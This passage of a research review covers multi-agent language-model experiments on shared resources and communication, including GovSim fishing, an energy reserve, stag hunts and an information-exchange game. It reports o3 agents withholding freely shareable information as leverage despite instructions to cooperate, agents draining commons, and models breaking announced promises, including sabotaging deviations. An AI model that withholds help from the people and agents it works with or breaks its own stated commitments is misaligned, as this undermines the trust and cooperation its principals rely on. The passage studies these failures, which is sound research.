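Much larger groups can also sustain a shared resource without messages if the game offers them a safe quota. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies for a shared-resource game with up to 256 players. The model first describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program, which plays 20 rounds without consulting the model again. The players are anonymous and cannot send messages. They learn only the state of the stock and how many players held back in the previous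 round.

In each round, with a stock S and n players, a player chooses between restrained extraction, which yields S/(2n), and intensive extraction, which yields S/n. If everyone is restrained, the group takes half the stock, and a resource that was full at the start of the round grows back completely. If everyone extracts intensively, the group takes everything and the resource never recovers. The restrained option is an equal share of a sustainable harvest, so players don't have to calculate or negotiate a limit.

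Willis and colleagues asked the models for some strategies that serve the group, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". When all players used such strategies, those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini achieved high total payoffs at every group size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies worked well in groups of four, but with 64 players they reached only about 50% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best. Across all possible histories of a short four-player game, Gemini's strategies called for restraint 33% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

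So a silent group can sustain a resource even with hundreds of members, but these players had two advantages over the fishermen in GovSim. One of their two options was the right quota, and they were instructed to care about the group.

### Silent groups under scarcity

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied silent agents without either advantage. Four agents running on the same model each represent an electricity user that generates power by day and needs more at night. They share an energy reserve. In each round, an agent decides how much of its daytime surplus to store for itself and how much to give to the reserve, then how much of its night-time demand to switch off and how much energy to draw from the reserve.

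The agents cannot communicate or see what the others gave and took, but they can see the level of the reserve and the expected inflow. They are told to keep their own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasts, and warned that heavy use of the reserve can reduce its future capacity for everyone. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this.

The reserve does not double like the fish in GovSim. With a level S, a capacity K and a growth rate r, its inflow each round is

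r · S · (1 − S/K)

The inflow is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and it peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full. Capacity starts at 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so the peak comes when the reserve holds 30 kWh, which is also its starting level. After using their own power, the four agents together still need 11 kWh per round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues held this demand constant and changed only the growth rate. They measured the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level.

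| Peak inflow per round | Demand per round | Gap, GPT-5.4-mini | Gap, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Gap, Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as the inflow could cover their needs. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because the agents could take everything they needed without harming anyone. In the scarcest condition, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

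The sacrifice needed to prevent this was small at the start. In the scarcest condition, the shortfall was 1.83 kWh per round, less than half a kWh for each agent, compared with a nightly demand of 10 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner acting for the whole group would do under the same rules, and found a common policy under which the reserve never fell below half full.

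These groups clearly did badly without messages. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not run a version with messages, so their results cannot show that the lack of messages was the cause.

### Giving agents the missing fact

If a group collapses because its agents have overlooked something, an experimenter can tell them what they missed. Piatti and colleagues did this with the universalization prompt, which they based on a theory that people judge whether an action is acceptable by imagining that everyone did it. The added line gives the agent both the safe limit and a reason to respect it. Survival time rose by four months on average.

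Those groups could still hold discussions, so the result shows that the weaker models lacked a fact their conversations had not supplied. It does not show that a group with this fact can do without conversation, because the agents may have needed discussion to turn the fact into a quota or to put pressure on anyone who exceeded it.

The prompt also has the advantage of reaching the agents before the first harvest, while the first discussion comes too late for models that always emptied the lake in the first month. Some of the four-month gain may therefore come from getting the information earlier rather than from facts being more effective than talk. The most useful comparison would be a silent group given the universalization prompt, but Yuan and colleagues left the prompt out of their silent games to see whether the agents could do this reasoning themselves.

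Piatti and colleagues also compared each model's survival time in the full game with its score in the solo harvest test, where no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. A straight line through the scores accounts for 92% of the variation in survival time (R² = 0.92). The ability to form beliefs about what other agents will do also had a correlation of 0.83 with survival.

These figures fit the idea that understanding matters more than talk, but two problems weaken this evidence. Eleven of the models lasted less than two months on average, so the relationship depends heavily on the other five. Stronger models also tend to be better at many tasks, including negotiation, so a high score on one test may reflect many other abilities.

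The solo test is also harder than the game in one respect. It uses many different stock sizes, while a group that never overfishes faces a full lake every month and needs only one correct answer. This may explain how GPT-4o preserved the lake in every silent run despite its modest test score.

The silent games run by Yuan and colleagues are better evidence on this point because the agent's reasoning changes while the model stays the same. Average survival rose from 3.2 months to 10.2 with no change in the model's training or in what the agents could say to each other.

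### Groups that could talk and still used up the resource

GPT-4o's failures in GovSim showed that discussion is not enough. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, in which groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents played a quite different game with and without communication.

The players move around an orchard with six trees and collect apples. The more apples remain on a tree, the faster new ones grow, but if a player takes the last apple, the tree disappears permanently. A bot that harvests without restraint plays in every game. One to three times per game, the experimenters remove each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. This gives nine scenarios, which every group plays in order from mildest to harshest.

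People who could communicate sent voice messages of up to ten seconds while playing. The GPT-4 agents could send a text of up to 50 words at every step. A converter described their surroundings to them in words. After each scenario, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and kept the lessons for the next one.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combined four measures into a resilience score: the apples left, the trees left, how equally the players shared the harvest, and how regularly each player got to eat. The outcomes for the four kinds of group were:

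| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| People | High resilience, which hardly fell as conditions became harsher | Slightly higher resilience |
| GPT-4 agents | Resilience fell sharply as conditions became harsher | Higher resilience at every level of disruption, but still low in the harshest scenarios |

Messages helped the GPT-4 agents much more than they helped people. With messages, the GPT-4 groups left more apples and trees, but they still tended to strip the orchard before the 250-step game ended. The resilience score also rewards slower decline and fairer sharing, so a higher score does not mean that the resource survived.

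People did not need messages to keep the orchard going. Communication did not bring the large average benefit that Balliet found in experiments with people, probably because the silent groups already did so well that talk could add little. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people refrained from taking the last apple on a tree. Only people played a longer game of 1,000 steps with slower regrowth, and on average about 60% of the trees were still standing, whether or not the players could communicate.

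The content of the agents' messages may explain part of their failure. The agents had to label each message with one of six categories. They mostly shared information about their surroundings, and fairly often announced their own plans. They rarely proposed a joint strategy or tried to reach an agreement, so they exchanged few messages that could have led to a common limit. People also rarely sent such messages, but they managed without them.

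Among newer models, the evidence on groups that talk and still deplete a common pool is only anecdotal. *The agents, they just want to talk*, by snats, describes five GPT-5.6 agents that raced to empty a shared pool of tokens even though they had a common message file. However, the pool refilled on a timer, so leaving tokens in it would not have made it grow.

### Not understanding regrowth

These failures have at least three possible causes, and messages can help more with some than others. The simplest is that agents misjudge how much they can safely take.

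Yuan and colleagues looked at what each agent asked for in the first month on the pasture. Many ReAct agents correctly calculated that the pasture recovers fully if half of it remains. Each then asked for the other half, which would be right for a single shepherd. If all five agents do this, they ask for 250 units from a stock of 100.

A message can correct this mistake if one agent has done the full calculation and shares it before the harvest. In the mixed groups that Curvo and colleagues tested, the weaker model had stronger partners that could do this, and it cut its catch after talking to them. A group of five identical models may have no agent that can point out the error. The Theory of Scene groups, for example, usually lost the pasture or the river in a single month, when the agents divided the whole stock by five instead of the sustainable half. The stock would not have collapsed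 so suddenly if only one agent had made the error.

Better reasoning can sometimes have the same effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the runs in the scarcest condition of the energy game with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. Its agents still sent no messages, which suggests that poor planning had caused much of its failure. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3 did not improve, so either more reasoning did not correct their planning or they had a different problem.

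### Not knowing what the others will do

An agent can understand the resource perfectly and still overfish because it expects the others to. Agents using the prediction methods that Yuan and colleagues tested often forecast that the others would take a lot, and then took a lot themselves before the resource ran out. With a method called ProAgent, which infers the others' intentions, the group depleted the river in the first month of all 50 games.

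Giving these agents a better understanding of the situation helped only slightly. When Yuan and colleagues added both questions from Theory of Scene to the simplest prediction method, average survival rose from 3.9 months to 4.7. The agents could now recognise that they had to divide the resource, but they still based their catch on what they expected the others to take.

Cheap-talk theory predicts that messages are most likely to help here, since a public proposal can lead each agent to expect restraint from the others. A proposal also replaces a lot of guesswork, particularly in large groups, because a single announced quota would cover everyone. With 100 agents, HypMinds tried to predict 92 of the other 99, and 48% of its decisions failed because the reply became too long or unreadable.

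Agents can also get this assurance without a message. Those given the Theory of Scene text read that the others would reason as they did, which was usually true because they all used the same model and instructions. It might be false in a group of agents from different developers. Yuan and colleagues paired different models in a simpler game, in which two agents had to choose either the same target or different ones. Pairs using Theory of Scene succeeded in at least 98% of those games on average. But both agents still had the same instructions, and neither could gain at the other's expense.

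### Preferring to take more

Messages are least able to help when an agent knows the safe limit, expects the others to respect it, and wants to exceed it anyway. Willis and colleagues came close to isolating this cause of collapse, since their game supplies the safe option and only the instructions differ. They had the models write some strategies that serve the group and others in response to prompts such as "selfish" and "opportunistic".

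For Claude and GPT, groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew. Gemini's strategies maintained good outcomes in groups of four, even when all the strategies were selfish, but not in larger groups. A selfish player has more reason to show restraint in a small group, because it bears a larger share of the damage it causes.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and instructions of others who earn more. In groups of four, total payoffs settled 91% of the way from worst to best, and 56% of users kept the group-minded instructions. In groups of 64, payoffs fell to 15% and only 19% of users kept those instructions. The players could not communicate, so the simulation does not show whether messages would have slowed the decline. But ordinary messages do not change the payoffs, so a player in a large group would still earn more by taking more.

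Agents that seem selfish may be impatient. In calculations by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, purely self-interested users who valued each round at 95% of the one before preserved the energy reserve in every condition. At 90%, they drained it under scarcity, with a gap of 0.582 in the harshest condition, close to Grok's 0.576. If these percentages are read as the chance that another round follows, users at 95% expect 20 rounds and users at 90% expect 10. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the collapse. A message that made agents take later rounds more seriously could help, but an agent that cared only about the present would have no reason to act on it.

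Language models may still respond to words that leave their payoffs unchanged. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage a resource for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. In one run they describe, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month and then cut its harvest as the others explained their norm. With a newcomer, the group preserved the resource in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 without one, and average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6.

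The newcomer also joined without knowing what the group had done before, so the discussion may have informed it without making it less greedy. Piatti and colleagues did not run the same test without communication, and the difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The bot in the orchard game is a clearer case, because no argument can change its behaviour. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect that groups with communication limited the bot's access to the apples, which would explain why they shared the harvest slightly less equally. If so, communication helped the groups act against the bot.

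In most of these experiments, the causes are hard to tell apart. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor grasp of renewal and a failure to coordinate could all produce the pattern they observed. An experimenter could separate the causes by first giving silent agents the safe limit, then adding a reliable forecast of what the others will take, and then allowing messages. If the group still drained the reserve with both the limit and the forecast, a lack of that information could not be the reason.

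In the 2026 studies by Yuan, Willis, Bracale Syrnikov and their colleagues, agents never exchanged messages, so the studies don't measure how messages would affect newer models. Lorè and colleagues tested agents with and without messages in 2026, but in two-player games that had no renewable resource. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues made the comparison with a renewable resource, but their agents ran on GPT-4, a model first released in 2023.

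## How discussion settles on a common limit

In GovSim's lake scenario, discussion can preserve the fish stock only if it gives the five agents a limit that they then use when choosing their catches. Piatti and colleagues print part of one such discussion among GPT-4 agents, and the prompts they used show how its outcome carries over to the next harvest.

### From the catch report to the next harvest

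The mayor opens by reporting that John, Kate, Emma and Luke each caught 10 tons and Jack caught 9. John works out that the group has taken 49 tons and left 51, so the lake will be full again next month. He warns that they are "cutting it close", since a larger catch by any of them could start to deplete the stock. He asks whether they should set a collective limit. Kate agrees and proposes a group limit of 40 tons a month, or 8 each. She argues that leaving more fish to reproduce would bring a healthier population and steadier incomes.

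Kate's reason is mistaken, because leaving more than 50 tons in the lake adds nothing to the next month's stock. Each agent catches 2 tons a month less under the lower limit than under a limit of 10. The lower limit does provide a safety margin, because one agent can exceed its quota by 10 tons without shrinking the stock.

The published excerpt ends with Kate's proposal, but the prompts show what happens next. The chat does not include a vote. After it ends, each agent writes its own planning note, and one example note records that the community agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person. Each note becomes part of that agent's memories, and the prompt for the next harvest includes key memories.

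The software does not store or enforce a quota, so an agreement can affect the fish only through the notes that agents write. An agent that writes down only a general wish to protect the lake, with no number, has no quota at the next harvest.

Piatti and colleagues state that in most conversations the agents coordinated on limits at or below the sustainability threshold. They don't give a count or compare the agreed limits with the later catches. They also found GPT-4-turbo too cautious, since its agents often argued for less than the sustainable amount per person. Yet these agents caught 109 tons each over the year on the lake, while a quota of 8 tons a month would have given them 96. The agents must often have settled on more than 8 tons or taken more than they agreed.

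Groups of GPT-4o agents fished too little, catching about 6 tons per agent per month. When Piatti and colleagues added the universalization prompt, which states the threshold, the yearly catch rose from 71 tons per agent to 117, close to the maximum of 120. The agents could talk in both versions, so discussion alone had not led them to the best limit.

### Counting what the agents said

To find out what the agents talked about, Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every utterance into one of eight categories, which they then grouped into three:

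- **Information:** sharing facts, identifying a problem, proposing a solution.
- **Negotiation:** persuading, seeking consensus, expressing disagreement.
- **Relational:** excusing one's own behavior, punishing someone else's.

One of the researchers also labelled 100 random utterances by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo on 72% of them. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 81%. Agreement on the three broad groups must be at least as high as on the eight categories, because some disagreements fall within a group. The labelling prompt contained the utterance without the surrounding conversation, which makes a short reply such as "that works for me" hard to classify.

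The body of the paper by Piatti and colleagues puts negotiation at 54% of utterances, information at 45% and relational talk at 1%, but the introduction gives 62% for negotiation. The higher figure equals the plain average of the 12 combinations of model and scenario in the appendix. The lower one may come from pooling all utterances, which would give more weight to combinations with longer conversations, but Piatti and colleagues don't explain the difference.

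Whichever figure is right, a large share of negotiation in the discussion does not show that negotiating made the agents take less of the resource. The table lists that share alongside the number of runs in which the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% (5 of 5 runs) | 79% (1 of 5) | 79% (2 of 5) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68% (5 of 5) | 74% (0 of 5) | 64% (1 of 5) |
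| Claude 3 Opus | 66% (3 of 5) | 66% (4 of 5) | 55% (0 of 5) |
| Qwen-110B | 66% (2 of 5) | 20% (0 of 5) | 30% (1 of 5) |

GPT-4o's agents negotiated equally often in all three scenarios, with very different results. Claude 3 Opus's river groups always collapsed before their first discussion, so although more than half of what they said was negotiation, it came too late to prevent the collapse. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between negotiation and survival is 0.44, or 0.23 without Qwen-110B's pasture and river results. With so few data points, neither value is strong evidence.

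The categories also don't match the steps by which agents reach a limit. A proposed quota counts as information because it is a proposed solution, although GPT-4-turbo might equally have labelled Kate's suggestion as consensus seeking. An appeal to fish responsibly counts as negotiation even if it contains no number. The labels don't show whether the proposed limit was safe, whether the others accepted it, or how much they caught next.

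Even a perfect record of proposals would not show whether they affected the catches, because agents may agree on a catch they would have chosen anyway. John, Kate and the others had taken 49 tons before anyone spoke. The state of the resource can also affect the conversation, since a group whose lake survives has more months to talk, and a group in trouble has more problems to report. To measure the effect of a proposal, an experimenter would have to change only the number in it and see whether the next catches change.

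### When a selfish newcomer joins

When a profit-seeking newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The newcomer was also told that it did not care whether any fish remained and was willing to break rules to succeed.

Piatti and colleagues reproduce a discussion in which the villagers confront a newcomer called Luke. The group has just caught 80 tons of fish, including 40 by Luke, and only 20 remain. John expresses concern, mentions Luke's catch and asks him to consider adjusting his strategy. Luke admits that his approach was "more aggressive" and says he is open to a more balanced one. He suggests a meeting to plan sustainable fishing but doesn't name an amount.

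The fall in the survival rate looks like a measure of how often such persuasion fails, but most of the failed runs never gave the villagers a chance to persuade anyone. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out when each run ended:

| Scenario | Lasted 12 months, no newcomer | Lasted 12 months, with newcomer | Month in which the failed newcomer runs lost the resource |
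|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | none failed |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | month 4 in three runs, month 5 in two |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | month 2 in one run, month 3 in one, month 4 in three |

The newcomer arrives in month 4 and harvests before its first discussion. Two river groups had already failed by then, and six other groups lost their resource in the newcomer's first harvest. On the river, the newcomer seems to have taken about 77 of the 100 units that month, while the four villagers took about 6 each. This estimate is based on the published equality score and assumes the villagers took equal amounts.

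The villagers talked to the newcomer before it was too late in only seven of the 15 runs. Of those seven groups, the five on the lake survived and the two on the pasture failed a month later. Talk therefore looks more effective than the overall survival rate suggests, though the lake is also the scenario where GPT-4o groups survive without talking.

The test has two further weaknesses as evidence about persuasion. First, the villagers' instructions also changed when the newcomer was added, and now described them as locals who care about their village and its people. Second, the newcomer had a selfish reason to listen, since even someone who only wants money earns more from a lake that lasts.

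### One-word messages in a stag hunt

Of the experiments that deal most directly with how agents coordinate their choices by talking, only GovSim, with its lake, pasture and river, involves shared resources. The others use simpler games, which make it easier to see whether a message changed a decision. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt, in which hunting stag is the best choice if the others do it too and a mistake if they don't. In one version, each agent could send a single word.

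The agents ran on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Groups with one agent from each model cooperated 0% of the time without messages and 96.7% with them. Groups with two agents from each of two model families cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them. Their average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0, and its standard deviation fell from 11.8 to zero. Madmoun and Lahlou report the same pattern for GPT-4o and o1-preview, with no cooperation without messages and perfect coordination with them.

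This effect is about as large as possible, and a single word cannot convey an argument or a moral appeal. The agents evidently understood the game well enough to hunt stag once they expected the others to, but they had lacked that expectation. The higher silent rate among related models fits this explanation, since similar models may be better at anticipating each other.

Messages should help a fishing group in the same way if all its members know the safe catch and fear that the others will exceed it. But the fishing problem differs from the stag hunt in two ways. Fishing agents have to calculate a limit, while the hunters only choose between given options. An agent can also gain in the short run by exceeding a quota that the others respect, whereas a hunter does best by hunting stag once everyone else does.

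Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game that does include this temptation, a ten-round public goods game in which four agents can pay to punish one another. They used two multipliers for the tokens that agents contribute:

| Multiplier | Contributions, silent | Contributions, with messages | Average payoff, silent | Average payoff, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
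| 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6 and four members, each token an agent contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that agent, the same rate of return as leaving a ton of fish in GovSim's lake. Messages raised contributions in this version but lowered the average payoff by 31%. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signaled cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

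Exploitation can't explain the lower average, because it only moves tokens from one player to another. Higher contributions would have raised the average, since the group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed. The loss must have come from punishment, which destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished player. In another part of the study, what appears to be the same game without messages produced an average payoff of 211.7. Payoffs therefore vary a good deal between batches of runs, but by less than the drop that came with messages.

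With a multiplier of 4.0, each contributed token returns exactly one token to its owner. The agent loses nothing by contributing, so it no longer has a reason to leave contributing to the others. Messages brought complete cooperation only in this version, and nearly complete cooperation only in the stag hunt. In both games, the agents had little or nothing to gain by breaking an agreement that the others kept.

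### Steadier choices in two-player games

The experiment by Lorè and colleagues was much larger, with 19,200 pairs of agents. In the version with messages, each agent wrote its message before seeing the other's, then chose action A or B. The experimenters didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be. They described each of the four games in six ways (for example as a business, environmental or team situation), and ran 100 pairs with messages and 100 without for every combination of game, description and model.

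Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised joint cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and 72% with them. In the stag hunt, the share of rounds in which both hunted stag rose from 56% to 83%. These figures are averages across four models, all with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results differed sharply between models.

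| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, silent | With messages | Choosing stag in the stag hunt, silent | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 91% | 48% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 76% | 57% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 82% | 91% | 92% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 80% | 87% | 86% |

When they could not communicate, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action after every round. They did so even in Harmony, where one action is always better, and often both members of a pair changed at the same time. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating their last output, but did not test this. Messages broke the pattern and so produced a large gain in cooperation, but that gain is little evidence of how messages would affect models that don't alternate this way.

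For Gemma and Falcon, messages raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by about 10 percentage points and made no clear difference in the stag hunt, where most agents already chose stag. The contrast with the four-player stag hunt, where cooperation began at zero, suggests that the effect of messages depends heavily on what a model does without them. GovSim's lake and pasture results suggest the same.

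With messages, models switched choices significantly less often in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, but significantly more often in five. All five increases involved Gemma or Falcon, in games that the prompt described as a social or team situation. Lorè and colleagues don't identify a cause. GovSim's prompts also describe a social situation, with named neighbors and a mayor, so messages may not help small models there.

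### Content or just more text

A message adds text to the prompt as well as information, and either could change the next action. To separate them, Lorè and colleagues took finished games with messages and replayed each decision. They kept the rules and the earlier rounds fixed and replaced only the text just before the choice. Instead of letting the model pick an action, they read off the probability it gave to A. If this probability is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that two independent choices differ is

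E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The squared term measures how far the model's preference moves between rounds, and the other two terms measure how undecided it is within each round. A model with a steady 90% preference for A has an expected switching rate of 18%, all of it due to indecision.

The table shows how many percentage points each replacement lowered the expected switching rate, compared with no message at all. A negative number means the replacement made switching more likely. The unrelated text was a string of plain facts, such as the color of the sky.

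| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Unrelated text | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's message | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

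Message content mattered for Qwen. When the text was presented as a message from its partner, Qwen switched 21 points less with a real message than with unrelated text. But unrelated text that wasn't labeled as a partner's message still gave more than half the benefit of a real message. It worked mainly by giving Qwen a firmer preference within each round, while real messages also kept that preference from changing between rounds.

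For Falcon, unrelated text had as much stabilizing effect as the partner's message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message had almost no stabilizing effect. But Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points in the full games, so most of that drop must have come from something the replay held fixed or left out, such as earlier messages or the steadier history they helped create.

Qwen also responded as strongly to its own message, shown under the partner's name, as to the partner's real message. Perhaps the two agents usually wrote much the same thing. If so, the message helped because it stated cooperative intent and appeared to come from the other player, and the details of the partner's plan added little.

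A second set of replays varied the partner's action in the previous round and the message the agent then read. The partner either promised to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or said it would put its own score first. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points after the partner had chosen A and lowered it by 24 points after the partner had chosen B. The overall interaction between the partner's last action and the message went in the same direction for all four models. The effect of a message therefore depended on the partner's recent behavior, and an offer of restraint may work differently when it comes from an agent that has just overfished.

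Lorè and colleagues also identified a component of Qwen's and Falcon's internal activity that differed between cooperative and selfish messages in the prisoner's dilemma, and removed it whenever an agent chose an action. Removing it at one layer raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen's steady play evidently depended on that component, but they did not try removing a random component of the same size, so the disruption might not be specific to what the messages said.

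GovSim's communication ablation had no such filler control, so some of its effect could come from the added text, whatever it said. For Falcon, added text accounted for most or all of a message's immediate effect. The larger models in GovSim may be less sensitive to filler, but Piatti and colleagues did not test this.

### When agents bargain over something free

Negotiation can also stop a group from doing something simple. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which agents have nothing to bargain over. Ten agents running on the same model hold different pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks.

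Sending is free, and the sender keeps its copy. The agents have instructions to cooperate and maximize the revenue of the whole system, so an agent does best by asking for everything it needs, sending whatever others ask for, and submitting each task as soon as it is complete. A program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks.

OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, a general measure of capability had almost no correlation with the result (r = 0.16), although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation. To find where the groups went wrong, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece and the agents only had to respond. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit.

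| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The figures are rounded percentages of the best possible output. o3 could clearly do the tasks, since it came close to the maximum once it no longer had to rely on other o3 agents for answers. Its written reasoning suggests that the agents were holding those answers back. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of o3's private thoughts and in none of those from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, which would stall the exchange if all ten agents did the same.

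The evidence that agents deliberately withheld information is weaker for o3-mini. Its agents answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game, yet output fell by two thirds when software made the requests for them. An agent that wanted to withhold information should have done so in both versions. The automated requests may have overwhelmed the agents or changed how they understood their role. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, private thoughts are also uncertain evidence of motive, because a model can write a justification that did not determine its choice.

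Spelling out the three-part policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. The agents could already exchange unlimited requests and pieces, so a lack of communication was not holding them back. In GovSim, too, agents that could already talk did better once their prompts contained the missing rule.

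Unlike fishing in a lake, using information leaves just as much for the other agents, so the experiment can't show that o3 would overfish. Waiting for others to commit before cooperating may even be sensible when supplies are limited. In the mixed fishing groups that Curvo and colleagues tested, the GPT-4o-mini agent accepted 10 tons on the condition that everyone else kept to it, which protected it from being the only one to limit its catch. But under GovSim's labels, an offer in the information game to trade one piece for another would probably count as negotiation, even though the group would have done better if the agent had simply sent the piece.

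## Whether agents keep the promises they make

When Kate proposed a catch of 8 tons each in the GovSim discussion, she described what everyone should do. If she had said "I will take 8 tons", she would have made a promise that the others could rely on when choosing their own catches. An agent can exploit promises by believing the others', working out how many fish they will leave, and taking those fish. It can also make a false promise to get the others to hold back while it takes more.

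GovSim's utterance categories do not include promises, so the evidence on whether agents keep them comes from other experiments. None of these experiments uses a resource that regrows from what the agents leave unharvested.

### Commitments among people

Psychologists have long argued about why discussion makes people more cooperative, whether by making them feel that they belong to a group or by leading them to make commitments that they then honor. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested these explanations by varying how much good a cooperative act did for the group. If people cooperate out of concern for their group, discussion should help more when cooperating achieves more, but if they cooperate because they gave their word, it should help about equally in both cases. Discussion helped equally, and other analyses gave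 more direct evidence that group members made commitments and kept them.

Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also rejects group identity as the main explanation, and argues that discussion activates social norms. The two accounts are compatible, since keeping one's word is itself a norm. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Camera and colleagues ran with strangers, cooperation fell when people could publicly commit to actions.

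### An experiment with assigned announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine language models would keep to a public announcement. They gave each model the rules of a game with three, four or five players, told it what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked for its actual choice. They asked five times for each situation and took the most common answer as the model's decision.

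Each of the six games lasts one round. Two are a fishing game and a public goods game. In the other four, players decide whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the bill will be split, whether to volunteer for a task that someone must do, whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when less than half full, or how hard to work when the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes.

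To find out whether a player has something to gain by breaking a promise, Shi and colleagues assume that everyone else keeps theirs. If uᵢ is the payoff of player i, aᵢ is its announced action and a₋ᵢ stands for the announced actions of the others, the gain from the best deviation is

Γᵢ = max { uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) : x any available action } − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In the fishing game, each of n players catches between 0 and 5 fish. If the total is at most 3n, everyone keeps their catch; otherwise, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. With three players, the limit is 9 fish.

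The incentive to break a promise, Γ, depends on how far the announced total is below the lake's limit. Suppose one player announced 1 fish and the other two announced 0. The first player can take 5 without endangering the lake, so Γ = 5 − 1 = 4. If all three announced 3, the total is exactly at the limit of 9. Taking one more fish would destroy the lake and leave the player with nothing, and taking fewer would yield less than 3, so Γ = 0.

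Shi and colleagues sort broken promises into four classes by their effect on the player and on the group. In the fishing game, the group's outcome is whether the lake survives. The table shows how often the models broke a promise in each way when the situation allowed it, averaged over all the games.

| Class | Player's payoff | Group's outcome | Rate when possible | Example with three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
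| Win-win | rises | no worse | 72.9% | announced 1, others announced 0; takes 5 |
| Selfish | rises | worse | 38.4% | cannot occur in the fishing game |
| Altruistic | no higher | better | 27.7% | announced 2, others announced 8 in total; takes 0 |
| Sabotaging | no higher | no better | 19.3% | all announced 3; takes 4 |

Under Shi and colleagues' definitions, a selfish deviation is impossible in the fishing game because anyone who destroys the lake also gets nothing. Yet they report rates of selfish deviation of up to 7% in that game for groups of four.

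### Results in the fishing game

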